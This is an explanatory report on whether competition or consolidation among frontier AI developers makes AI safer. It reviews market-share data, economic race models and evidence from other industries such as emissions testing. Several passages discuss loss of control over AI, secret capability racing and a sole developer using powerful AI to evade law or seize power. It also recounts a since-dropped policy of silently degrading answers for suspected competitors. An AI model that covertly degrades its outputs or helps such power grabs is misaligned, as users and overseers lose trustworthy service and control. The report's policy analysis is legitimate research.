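# Competition and Consolidation among Frontier AI Developers and Their Effect on Safety

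## The question and the industry it concerns

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A handful of American companies do this, competing for customers, researchers, capital and computing chips. Economists, lawyers and people in the industry disagree about whether a country is safer with many such companies, a few, or one. The disagreement is partly about competition policy, the field of law and economics that deals with monopolies and mergers. It is also about AI risk, which includes accidents, deliberate misuse and the possible loss of human control over a very capable system.

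Officials who think fewer developers are safer have reason to allow mergers, let rivals agree to slow down, or combine the work into a single national project, while those who think more developers are safer have reason to block mergers and help newcomers get computing power.

### The frontier developers in December 2026

Three American companies lead frontier AI development: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; and Google, which makes Gemini. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which makes Grok, and Meta, which makes the Muse and Llama models, also train large models and sometimes come close to the leaders. Microsoft and Amazon mostly work with other companies' models, according to Pejic's *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (2026).

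The order depends on the test. In mid-November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on its composite measure of capability, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra tie for first on a similar index from the research group Epoch AI (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). The order is different on Arena, a site where users vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them. Google holds the first three places there, Meta the fourth and Fable 5.2 the seventh, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The votes measure which answers people like, which is not quite the same as what a model can do, and many of the gaps are small enough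 to count as ties.

Positions also change within weeks. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) ranked SpaceXAI level with OpenAI and behind only Anthropic. By late October, after Artificial Analysis had revised its index, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google's best model scored 50. Three weeks later, a Google model scored 60.

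Commentators disagree about which companies are in the race. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, counts two, Anthropic and OpenAI, because their best public models are tied. Pejic also counts two, but chooses Anthropic and Google because of their access to money. Anthropic can now raise it on the stock market and Google has its other businesses, while OpenAI had third-quarter revenue of $10 billion against Anthropic's $17 billion, and operating losses 24 times as large as Anthropic's. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, uses the spending records of businesses that use the payments company Ramp, and expects SpaceXAI to make it a three-way race. In October 6.3% of those businesses paid SpaceXAI, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. The number of frontier developers is therefore between two and five, and any argument that depends on an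 exact count is weak.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download and run, are close behind them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

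Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for the early part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?* draws on 17 benchmarks and estimates a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, knowingly or not, so the private figure is probably the better guide. Similarly, when Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in October with harder and mostly private tests, the gap between open and closed models grew from 3 points to 12. All these comparisons leave out any models the leading companies have built but not released.

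Because the lag is only three to ten months, a single remaining frontier developer in the United States would still have Chinese competitors, and anyone with enough hardware could download a model less than a year behind its best.

### Market structure and concentration

Market structure means how many producers a market has, how large they are relative to one another, and how easily new ones can enter. Concentration is how much of the market a few firms hold. Consolidation is a reduction in the number of independent producers through merger, takeover, exit or government order. A market can become more concentrated without consolidation if one firm outsells the rest.

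Economists usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. It runs from near zero, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly (100 squared). Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a market split 80–20 between two firms scores 6,800 and one split 50–50 scores 5,000.

The market shares below come from *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, a report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. They cover one part of the AI market, business spending on access to language models through a programming interface.

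| Developer | Share in 2025 (%) | Squared | Share in 2026 (%) | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | 1,600 | 55 | 3,025 |
| OpenAI | 27 | 729 | 31 | 961 |
| Google | 21 | 441 | 9 | 81 |
| Sum | 88 | 2,770 | 95 | 4,067 |

The firms outside the table would add little to the sum, at most 25 points in 2026 if a single company held the entire remaining 5%. Dividing 10,000 by the sum gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. That number fell from about three and a half to about two and a half in a year.

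The exact figures may be unreliable. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and its report is based on a survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026). Pejic points out that Google sells much of its AI bundled with its office software and cloud services, and this measure does not count those sales. The consumer market also has a different leader, OpenAI. In *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier put its share of consumer AI services at roughly 60% in January 2026, which alone would contribute 3,600 points.

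A more basic problem is that the index measures sales, and a company with few sales can still train a dangerous model or push its rivals to hurry. SpaceXAI has very few customers in the table, yet in August its model was level with OpenAI's. The number of companies able to build at the frontier probably matters more for safety than their shares of revenue.

### National champions and safety externalities

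A national champion is a firm that a government favors or protects as its country's main producer. The usual justification is that the country needs one strong supplier more than it needs competition. Frazier finds an early American example in the telegraph company Western Union, which defended its growing market share by arguing that the country needed a seamless national network. He compares the resulting American price of 38 cents for ten words with the English price of 25 cents for twenty.

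A safety externality is the harm from a firm's risk-taking that falls on others and that the firm therefore ignores. Suppose, with invented figures, that a month of extra testing would remove a 1% chance of an accident that does $10 billion of damage, which is an expected damage of $100 million. If the company would bear only a tenth of that damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, testing is worth only $10 million to the company, and the other $90 million is the externality. If the month's delay would cost the company $50 million, mostly because a rival would take its customers, it skips the testing. Without the rival, the delay might cost only $5 million, and the company would test.

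This is racing, which means developing faster, or with less safety work, than a firm would choose if no rival could overtake it. But removing the rival did not remove the externality. If the month had cost the monopolist $20 million, it would also have skipped the testing, even though the testing was worth $100 million to everyone together.

### The case for fewer developers and the case for more

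*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argues that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several, because training costs so much and each additional use costs so little. Vipra and Korinek expect mostly bad effects from this, including higher prices, inequality and an economy that depends on one model with one set of faults. But they also see a possible benefit to having fewer developers. Competitive pressure may lead developers to release products sooner and spend less on safety research, so a concentrated industry might take more account of accidents and malicious use. The invented example shows why they are right to be cautious about this benefit. It comes from relieving competitive pressure, and a company relieved of that pressure still has reason to prevent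 harm only to the extent that it would bear the losses itself.

The other half of the case for concentration is about oversight. An inspector with three companies to watch can know each of them well, and every additional developer is one more place from which someone could steal a model. Frazier opposes concentration but accepts that having many labs at the frontier may make theft of weights or loss of control more likely. He suspects that such worries were behind a plan, allegedly considered by officials under President Biden, to limit how many companies worked at the frontier.

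He thinks competition makes products safer. He expects a large company choosing between two equally capable models to buy the one it trusts more, which would lead developers to compete on safety as they do on price. He thinks a small group of protected firms would grow close to its regulators and stop improving. He describes the choice as between the possible harm of a new technology and the certain harm of a stagnant one. "Certain" is too strong, because he draws this conclusion from the telegraph and the drug industry.

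*Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), written for a Georgetown University research center on technology and security, is more concerned with resilience. Corrigan warns of a "digital monoculture" in which a few developers build nearly identical systems with the same weaknesses and blind spots. He thinks a more varied American industry might have produced a competitor like the Chinese company DeepSeek. He does not claim that more competition is always better. He cites research that found an inverted-U relationship, in which some competition makes firms innovate more but too much leaves them without the profits to fund it. He wants a contestable market, which firms can enter and leave fairly easily and in which no single firm has outsized power over the others.

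Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, thinks the main issue is who gets to decide. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he recalls an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to the company's assumption that the decision was its to make. On safety, he argues that medicine and aviation improved because outsiders could find mistakes and challenge assumptions, so shutting most researchers out of the frontier leaves errors in place. He proposes a well-funded public research commons rather than more companies, so he agrees with Frazier only in part.

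Much of the disagreement is about whether mistakes are recoverable. Error correction works well when a failure is visible and limited and somebody can learn from it. If a failure at one company could do irreversible damage, each additional developer adds another chance of it happening, and what the others learn afterward helps little.

Vipra and Korinek take a middle view, that rules matter more than the number of competitors. They would have antitrust authorities keep the market open to new entrants while regulators treat the leading developers somewhat like public utilities, with standards for safety, privacy and reliability and duties of disclosure and equal access. A limit on speed or risk that binds every developer at once would relieve the pressure to race without removing any competitor. Frazier also distrusts this approach. He argues that regulators tend to judge new risks more harshly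 than familiar ones, and may lock in older, less safe designs along with the firms that make them.

### Three outcomes and four questions

Advocates of competition and of consolidation both tend to call their choice better without saying which outcome it improves, so this report separates safety, innovation and accountability. Safety is how often and how badly an industry's products and operations hurt people, including people who never bought anything. Innovation is how quickly new and better products reach users, and how varied those products are. The definition includes variety because, as Corrigan reports, large firms spend more on research but lean toward incremental improvements, while small firms more often release products that disrupt the market. Accountability is whether people outside an organization can find out what it is doing and make it stop, change its conduct or pay for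 harm. Accountability applies to governments too, since a national project could be careful and inventive and still answer to only one official.

Other industries have gone through monopoly, competition and consolidation, and offer evidence on all three. They resemble AI only in some respects, so four questions help in judging how far a lesson from them applies to AI.

1. Who bears the harm? When a product injures the people who buy it, the seller loses customers. When it injures strangers, the seller may lose nothing. Someone who uses an AI model to write malicious software harms people who had no say in which model he used.

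2. Can buyers observe safety? Frazier's argument depends on this, and he points to a California law, SB 53, that makes developers disclose safety information. He also guessed that companies would hesitate over Grok because of its reputation for risk. Kharazian's figures now show Grok's maker gaining business customers quickly, though from a small base and with low prices, so they do not settle whether buyers ignored the risk or judged it acceptable. It may help that AI has some very large buyers: in the same data, 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that goes to OpenAI and Anthropic, and customers of that size can afford to run their own tests.

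3. Does an independent authority check? An inspector can examine what a buyer cannot, provided that the inspector has the expertise and does not depend on the firm. Frazier and Vipra and Korinek alike expect concentration to make regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it oversees, more likely.

4. Can customers or the government drop a failing supplier? They need a substitute that is nearly as good. Among the businesses in Kharazian's data 44.8% pay Anthropic and 40.6% pay OpenAI, while only 56.8% pay for any AI at all, so at least 28% must already pay both. A government that relies on a national champion has no such second supplier, and as Frazier notes of concentrated industries generally, it has to regulate gently for fear of losing the product altogether.

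## What economic models say about the number of developers

In the invented example of the skipped month of testing, one rival was enough to change the company's decision. Several researchers have modeled that decision formally, and they disagree about the effect of adding more rivals. In most of the models, risk rises with the number of developers. In one, risk is highest with two developers and falls as more enter. In another, two companies can restrain each other without government intervention. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how much of the danger each company treats as its own.

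### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0.

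The model also includes enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing. A team values a rival's success at 1 − e. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, so if the maximum capability μ is large, skill mostly decides the race and dropping precautions gains little.

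Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. They all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to the team, since the AI works with probability s and the difference between the two outcomes is then e. So the gain is εse/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. That costs ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

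s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

(If μ is at least en, the teams choose complete safety and the risk is zero.)

With μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 1 − 1/2, or 50%, for two teams and 1 − 1/5, or 80%, for five. A team competing against four others expects to win only a fifth of the time, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. Enmity (e) matters about as much as the number of teams. At e = 0.5, the risk falls to zero for two teams and to 60% for five.

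Information about capabilities changes the figures, mostly by raising the risk. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader cuts its safety just far enough to keep the runner-up from trying to overtake. With the same μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is then 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Adding teams can reduce the risk only if each team knows just its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks with safety, and the winner of a large field is rarely weak. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the formula gives a risk of 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. But at μ = 1 it gives 56% and 72%, and the larger field becomes safer only when the risk is already down to about 5%.

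Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge is usually the most helpful way to reduce their number. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) instead proposes reducing enmity without changing the number of groups. Under a windfall clause, developers promise in advance to give away a large part of any enormous profits from AI, which makes losing the race less bad. Suppose the winner gives away half, and the teams consider money going to the causes it funds 40% as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 1 then has the same effect as an enmity of 0.625, and the two-team risk with full information falls from 67% to 49%. However, a company rich enough to owe the money might also be powerful enough to break the promise.

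### A shared hazard and a contest for the lead

Real developers keep working after one of them wins, and a disaster at any of them could harm all the others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes both facts in a model of a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts a fixed 5% of its computing power into safety research, chooses what share to put into capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

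A lab that does more research reaches the end of the period sooner, but safety knowledge has less time to build up before each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab. Otherwise, each lab keeps a basic value B, and one of them also wins a prize Π for commercial leadership. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and in the main version a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

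Whether a lab will accept another month of delay depends on V, the cumulative hazard that the month removes. When the total risk of catastrophe is small, a V of 1% lowers that risk by roughly one percentage point.

1. The industry's total hazard is an average over the N labs, so one lab's delay removes only V/N of it.
2. The delay costs the lab r, the monthly rate at which it discounts the future, plus some of its chance at the prize. That second cost is κ(N − 1)π/N, where κ measures how much a month's lead matters and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain.
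3. The lab therefore accepts the delay only if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives the hurdle: V must be at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

A common rule limits every lab at once, so all the labs slow together. Nobody's odds of winning change and the whole hazard falls, which makes the hurdle only r. With three labs, r = 0.25% a month, κ = 7.5% and π = 1/2, a racing lab's hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25% a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

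The formula also shows why adding labs makes each of them race harder. Each lab counts a smaller fraction of the hazard it adds, and there are more rivals from whom it can take the prize. The prize becomes a smaller share of the total as labs multiply, but not by enough to reverse this. The hurdle is 5.0% for two labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. Gan converts these hurdles into speeds and risks:

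| Arrangement | Computing power for research (%) | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11 | 27.7 | 53 |
| Three racing labs | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Four or five racing labs | 95 | 14.6 | 81 |
| Three labs, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| Common rule | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7 | 30 | 47 |

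The 18 months and the 75% in this scenario come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates of what real labs do. Gan set the strength of the contest so that three labs would race at exactly that pace. The model is therefore not evidence that labs are racing this fast, but it is useful for exploring what would change if they were.

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The contest for the prize also explains less of the gap between racing and a common rule. Removing the contest first closes 69% of that gap, compared with 91% in the 75% case. These shares depend on the order in which the two causes of racing are removed, because each magnifies the other. Averaged over both orders, the shares are 44% in the 25% case and 65% in the 75% case.

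The 69-month figure deserves particular caution. Labs in the model earn nothing from customers along the way, so they lose only time by almost stopping research. The benefit of waiting also depends on safety knowledge growing as time passes. If safety research produced no new knowledge, delay would only prolong the exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. The version with at most a year's delay is probably closer to what a government would impose, and in that version the risk falls only from 75% to 47%.

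### What an additional developer adds

The effect of the number of labs in these calculations depends partly on a simplifying assumption. Gan divides a fixed amount of hazard among all the labs, so adding a fourth automatically makes the first three less dangerous. This isolates the change in incentives, but it is an odd way to model the addition of a lab.

The alternative is to fix the hazard per lab, so that each lab counts the same amount of its own danger however many rivals it has. By Gan's formula, the hurdle is then 7.5% a month with two labs, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. Each lab can therefore become a little more careful as the field grows beyond three. Total risk still rises with each added lab, from one to five, in the cases Gan calculated, because there are more labs at which something can go wrong.

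Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds, more surprisingly, that an additional developer adds no danger unless it is more reckless than all the others. The result depends on a different source of danger. In this model, the technology destroys everyone if it passes an unknown threshold. Each developer decides how far to loosen its restrictions, and only the loosest restrictions matter for the catastrophe. Looser restrictions also make a developer's product stronger in the contest that follows, but the most reckless developer bears the full loss of its own survival, however many others die with it.

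What does change with numbers is the reward for recklessness. In an even contest among N developers, a small increase in one developer's strength raises its chance of winning in proportion to (N − 1)/N². That is 1/4 with two developers, 2/9 with three and 4/25 with five. In a crowded field a small advantage is less likely to decide anything. For the simplest case, in which risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen, Polborn derives the probability of catastrophe as

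P = 1 / [1 + N²(1 + v/N) / ((N − 1)αv)],

where v is the value of winning compared with the loss from a catastrophe, and α is how strongly the contest favors the strongest product. With v = 0.1 and α = 3, P is 6.7% for two developers, 6.1% for three and 4.5% for five. With α = 30 it is 42%, 39% and 32%. A single developer has no contest to win and stays at the safe level. So going from one developer to two is what creates the danger, and going from two to five removes some of it, as long as nobody values winning more than survival.

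Whether this is reassuring about AI depends on the kind of danger. Polborn's threshold suits a danger built into the technology, such as a level of capability beyond which no known method keeps a system under control. Any company that passes that level endangers everyone, and a fifth company at the same level adds little further danger. But each new company does add its own chance of a stolen model or a botched test. Frontier developers face both kinds of danger, so it seems unsafe to count on extra rivals to make the industry more careful.

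Polborn also co-wrote a later model with a different result. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. When the same total resources are spread over more firms in the model, the firms put a larger share into speed, and development becomes faster and more dangerous.

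They also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only below a critical market size. Above it, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win. This could explain how the head of an AI company can sincerely warn about a technology while spending billions to build it.

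The critical size also matters for policy. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but in a market with few firms it may also make AGI safer, because they can spend more on both speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve matters in some conditions, and so can adding a cautious public developer. The second finding shows why counting companies can mislead. A government project that puts safety ahead of speed adds a developer but could still lower the risk, partly because private rivals respond by being more careful.

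### When rivals slow each other down

If one company's caution makes the others more cautious, a responsible developer could do a lot of good alone. In the Chicago model, competitors should also slow down when a firm convincingly commits to a slower, safer pace, according to UChicago Harris. Gan finds a much weaker effect. When one of three labs cuts its research share from 50% to the 0.06% it would have under a common rule, the other two reduce theirs only to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve.

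How rivals respond to one lab's small act of restraint depends on the number of labs, N. Near an even race, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times a lab's basic value B, and speed up if it is worth less. With two labs the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three labs the prize must be worth more than three times B, and with five labs more than fifteen times. One lab's restraint is therefore more likely to spread when there are few labs, which is an argument for fewer developers that does not depend on the size of the catastrophe.

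Voluntary safety promises do even less if they don't limit speed. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits that sets no limit on how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each lab gains as much as before from getting ahead. Audits might lead labs to do more safety work, which would help somewhat. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 53.6%, but the labs would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%. With the same safety share under a common rule, the risk would fall to 4.1%. The model does not cover how well the monitoring works, so this assessment applies only to the accord's effect on speed.

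Open publication has a much larger effect, at least in its ideal form. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, no lab can get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each lab's research also advances every other lab, so it changes the hazard and the arrival date for all of them in the same proportion. The labs then slow to the pace that a common rule would set, even though no one imposes one. Gan notes that real releases fall short of this ideal. They come late, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read them too. The catastrophe in the model is also a loss of control over AI, so the model omits the misuse of published findings by outsiders. Open-weight models that trail the frontier by three to ten months are far from the ideal, and releasing a model's weights does not reveal everything its developer learned.

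*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two firms that care only about profit would pace themselves, meaning deliberately limit capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without a government or a contract making them do so. The firms can change speed at any moment, from a full stop to a maximum of 1, and can react to each other, whereas each lab in Gan's model picks one research share for the whole period. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits is possible only when the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the level that safety work has reached.

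A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does, with α larger than β. There are three cases, depending on the hazard from racing:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. The left-hand factor is how much faster racing is than pacing, and α − β is how quickly both firms' profits grow when they advance together. The extra growth is worth more to them than the risk.
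- If the hazard is between that figure and (1 − g)α, either outcome can last. Each firm will pace if it expects the other to do so, and race if it expects a race.
- If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, the firms can sustain pacing, and racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. Even against a rival that never slows, a firm does better by easing off for a while.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately. This small difference is enough to keep both firms in a race that leaves each worse off than if they paced together. Faster safety progress and more patient firms both make pacing easier to sustain.

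In the low-hazard case, the hazard is low only compared with the firms' profits. Both firms would choose the race over permanent pacing even if they could sign a binding contract, but the hazard to everyone else could still be unacceptable.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. If a company can hide a new model for a period L before deployment reveals it, the company can race in secret and gain a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can react. With g = 0.5, a six-month delay would give it a lead equal to three months of full-speed development. In the middle case, companies can sustain pacing only up to a certain length of delay. In the high-hazard case they can sustain it however long the delay, and in the low-hazard case they cannot sustain it even without secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay by reporting on models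 before their release.

Information has the opposite effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model because teams there choose a safety level once, so learning that a rival is close behind only gives the leader a reason to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching each other and can respond if a rival accelerates, and expecting that response discourages them from accelerating in the first place. Frontier developers release models every few months and can change course between releases, which seems closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model. If the last stretch of development turned out to be very short, it would be closer to Armstrong and colleagues' model.

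*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) directly challenges the idea that greater danger produces restraint. In its model, the catastrophe enters every player's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out when a player decides when to deploy, and no catastrophe, however large, deters anyone. Fudenberg and Koh's result differs because their leader can lower the risk by waiting, since its own capability sets the danger for both firms. A company that expects a rival to deploy an equally dangerous system next month cannot lower the risk by waiting. Dziuda's reasoning then applies, because the company will suffer the catastrophe anyway. Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, so it cannot be used to compare two with five. But a leader with several close rivals has less control over the frontier, and each company would have to trust what it sees of all the others.

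### The risk that a monopolist would still take

A lone developer looks very safe in several of these models. In *Racing to the Precipice*, it has no rivals and takes every precaution. In Polborn's model, it stays at the safe level. In Gan's formula, setting N = 1 removes the contest and leaves a hurdle of r, the same as under a common rule. These results all depend on the assumption that the monopolist would lose everything it cares about in a catastrophe and takes into account everything that matters to anyone else.

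A real company would still ignore the safety externality. Suppose the company is worth W, and a catastrophe would destroy it and cause losses of L to everyone else. If one more month of delay reduces the hazard by V, the company gains V × W and loses r × W, so it waits only if V is at least r. The benefit to society is V × (W + L). If the only cost were the company's, society would want the delay whenever V was at least rW/(W + L). With r = 0.25% and outside losses nine times the company's value, the company waits only if a month's delay reduces the hazard by at least 0.25%, while society would want the delay for a reduction of 0.025% or more.

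Delay also has a cost to the public, since people wait longer for new medicines or cheaper services. If that cost is D a month, society's hurdle becomes (rW + D)/(W + L), which is still lower than the company's if D is less than r × L. With outside losses of $9 trillion, the monopolist is too hasty whenever a month's delay costs the public less than $22.5 billion. If the catastrophe could kill a large part of humanity, L is so large that the condition would almost certainly hold.

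The same criticism applies to a common rule that the companies write for themselves. Gan's common rule maximizes the labs' joint value, so its figure of 69 months is the best one for the industry, and Gan notes that the calculation leaves out losses outside the labs. Fudenberg and Koh likewise assume that firms lose only their profits in a disaster, and add that firms which took social losses into account would find it easier to pace. Merging all the labs into one would therefore do about the same as a perfect cartel. It would end the competition between them, which is most of the problem in the 75% scenario, but would not address the harm to outsiders.

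Lawsuits could in principle make a company pay for that harm. But *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) notes that a company cannot pay more than it has, so it may give too little weight to the largest disasters. The paper also notes that a company able to keep all competitors out would probably have weaker commercial reasons to be safe, though it would still have some.

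### What the models leave out

All of these race models assume a prize for getting ahead, but it is unclear how large or lasting that prize is. RAND, a research organization, describes two views of an early lead in AGI. In one, rivals invest and imitate until the lead erodes, as happened with earlier technologies. In the other, AGI is different enough that the leader could make its advantage permanent. Askell and colleagues mention research suggesting that companies that enter a market late often do better than those that enter first. The frontier so far fits the first view fairly well, because the leading companies have often changed places. Gan's model puts the risk with three racing labs at 75%, but it would be 49% if a lead mattered half as much as Gan assumes and 81% if it mattered twice as much. The market's past behavior is only weak evidence of how much a lead would matter in Gan's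 race, which takes place when AI is already doing much of the research and a few months may be worth far more.

These models also leave out reputation, so a developer never loses customers over an unsafe product unless it causes a catastrophe. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, say companies ordinarily have reasons to be careful, because customers pay more for safe products, accidents damage a company's name, injured people sue and regulators impose fines. They think these pressures most plausibly explain why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, have not abandoned safety. With enough of these pressures, competition could reward caution, as Frazier expects. But Askell and colleagues think the pressures are weaker for AI, since buyers cannot easily judge a complex model and much of the damage would fall on third parties.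 They also warn against relying on failures to reveal which products are unsafe when one failure could be irreversible.

Rivals may also find and publicize one another's mistakes, which is close to Andy Konwinski's argument that safety improves when outsiders can challenge assumptions. None of the models includes this effect, but Gan's tables allow a rough test. In them, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs and 75% with three. If everyone learned 1.5 times as much per month from safety research, the three-lab figure would fall to 59%, and at twice as much it would fall to 44%. So a third lab would have to speed up the whole industry's safety learning by somewhat more than half to offset the extra racing it causes. The requirement is so high partly because the labs respond to faster learning by racing faster, which cancels some of the gain. An additional lab might meet it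 with a really different approach to safety, but probably not if it were a near copy of the first two.

Finally, in these models a race that ends without a catastrophe counts as a success, whoever wins and whatever the winner does next. A company or government with sole control of a very powerful AI could use it to crush competitors, evade the law or take political power. The losing teams' enmity captures some of this harm, but only as a reason for them to race harder. The harm itself isn't part of the disaster risk that Armstrong and colleagues calculate.

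Adding competitors does not necessarily solve this problem. A winner-take-all race produces one winner whether it has one team or five, and the risk of disaster is higher with five. Competition limits a developer's power only if several developers survive with comparable systems, as they do in the models of Polborn and of Fudenberg and Koh. In that case, having a single developer can be either safer or more dangerous than having several. In Polborn's milder example, moving from two developers to one removes a 6.7% chance of catastrophe. The move makes people safer only if it adds less than about 6.7 percentage points to the chance of an equally bad abuse of power. In the example with the more decisive contest, the threshold is 42 points. No one has a good estimate of how much the move would increase the chance of such abuse, and the increase would depend heavily on who the sole developer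 was and who could overrule it.

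## Statistical studies of competition and safety in other industries

The race models mostly omit customers, who might switch from an unsafe seller to a safer one. Other industries have decades of records on accidents, deaths and cheating, and economists have used these records to test whether competition makes firms more or less careful. The results are mixed. More rivals made vehicle inspectors more lenient and banks riskier, while American nuclear plants became safer after utilities sold them to independent power companies. Competition among English hospitals raised deaths from heart attacks in the 1990s and lowered them after 2006.

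Comparing markets that have many competitors with markets that have few is not enough to show that competition affects safety. Markets with many competitors are usually in cities, where customers and staff also differ. The better studies use either a rule change that exposed some firms to more competition than others, or firms that had rivals nearby but no reason to respond to them.

### Inspectors whose customers want leniency

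New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. A garage therefore cannot attract customers by charging less, but it can attract them by passing cars that should fail, and the people who breathe those cars' exhaust have no say in the decision. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year than owners whose cars passed, and a garage that lost them also lost their repair business.

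Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analyzed 28 million vehicle emissions tests from 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They counted the competitors within 0.2 miles of each garage and controlled for neighborhood and for each car's model, age and mileage. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by 0.09 percentage points. Since 93% of cars pass, this means that slightly more than one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed passed. The first competitor had about three times the average effect, and the pass rate kept rising until about the sixth.

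This pattern could have innocent explanations. For example, garages close together might learn from each other how to get cars through the test. To check, Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 garages that test only the vehicles of their owners, such as police departments and universities. These garages have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby garages.

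They also compared older and newer cars, because the testing rules make one way of hiding a fault easier on older cars. A mechanic can clear the car's onboard computer, but this also resets several indicators, which take many miles of driving to set again. Cars from model year 2000 or earlier can pass with two indicators unset, and newer cars with only one. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and that of the newer cars by almost nothing. Older cars also fail more often, which leaves more room for leniency, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

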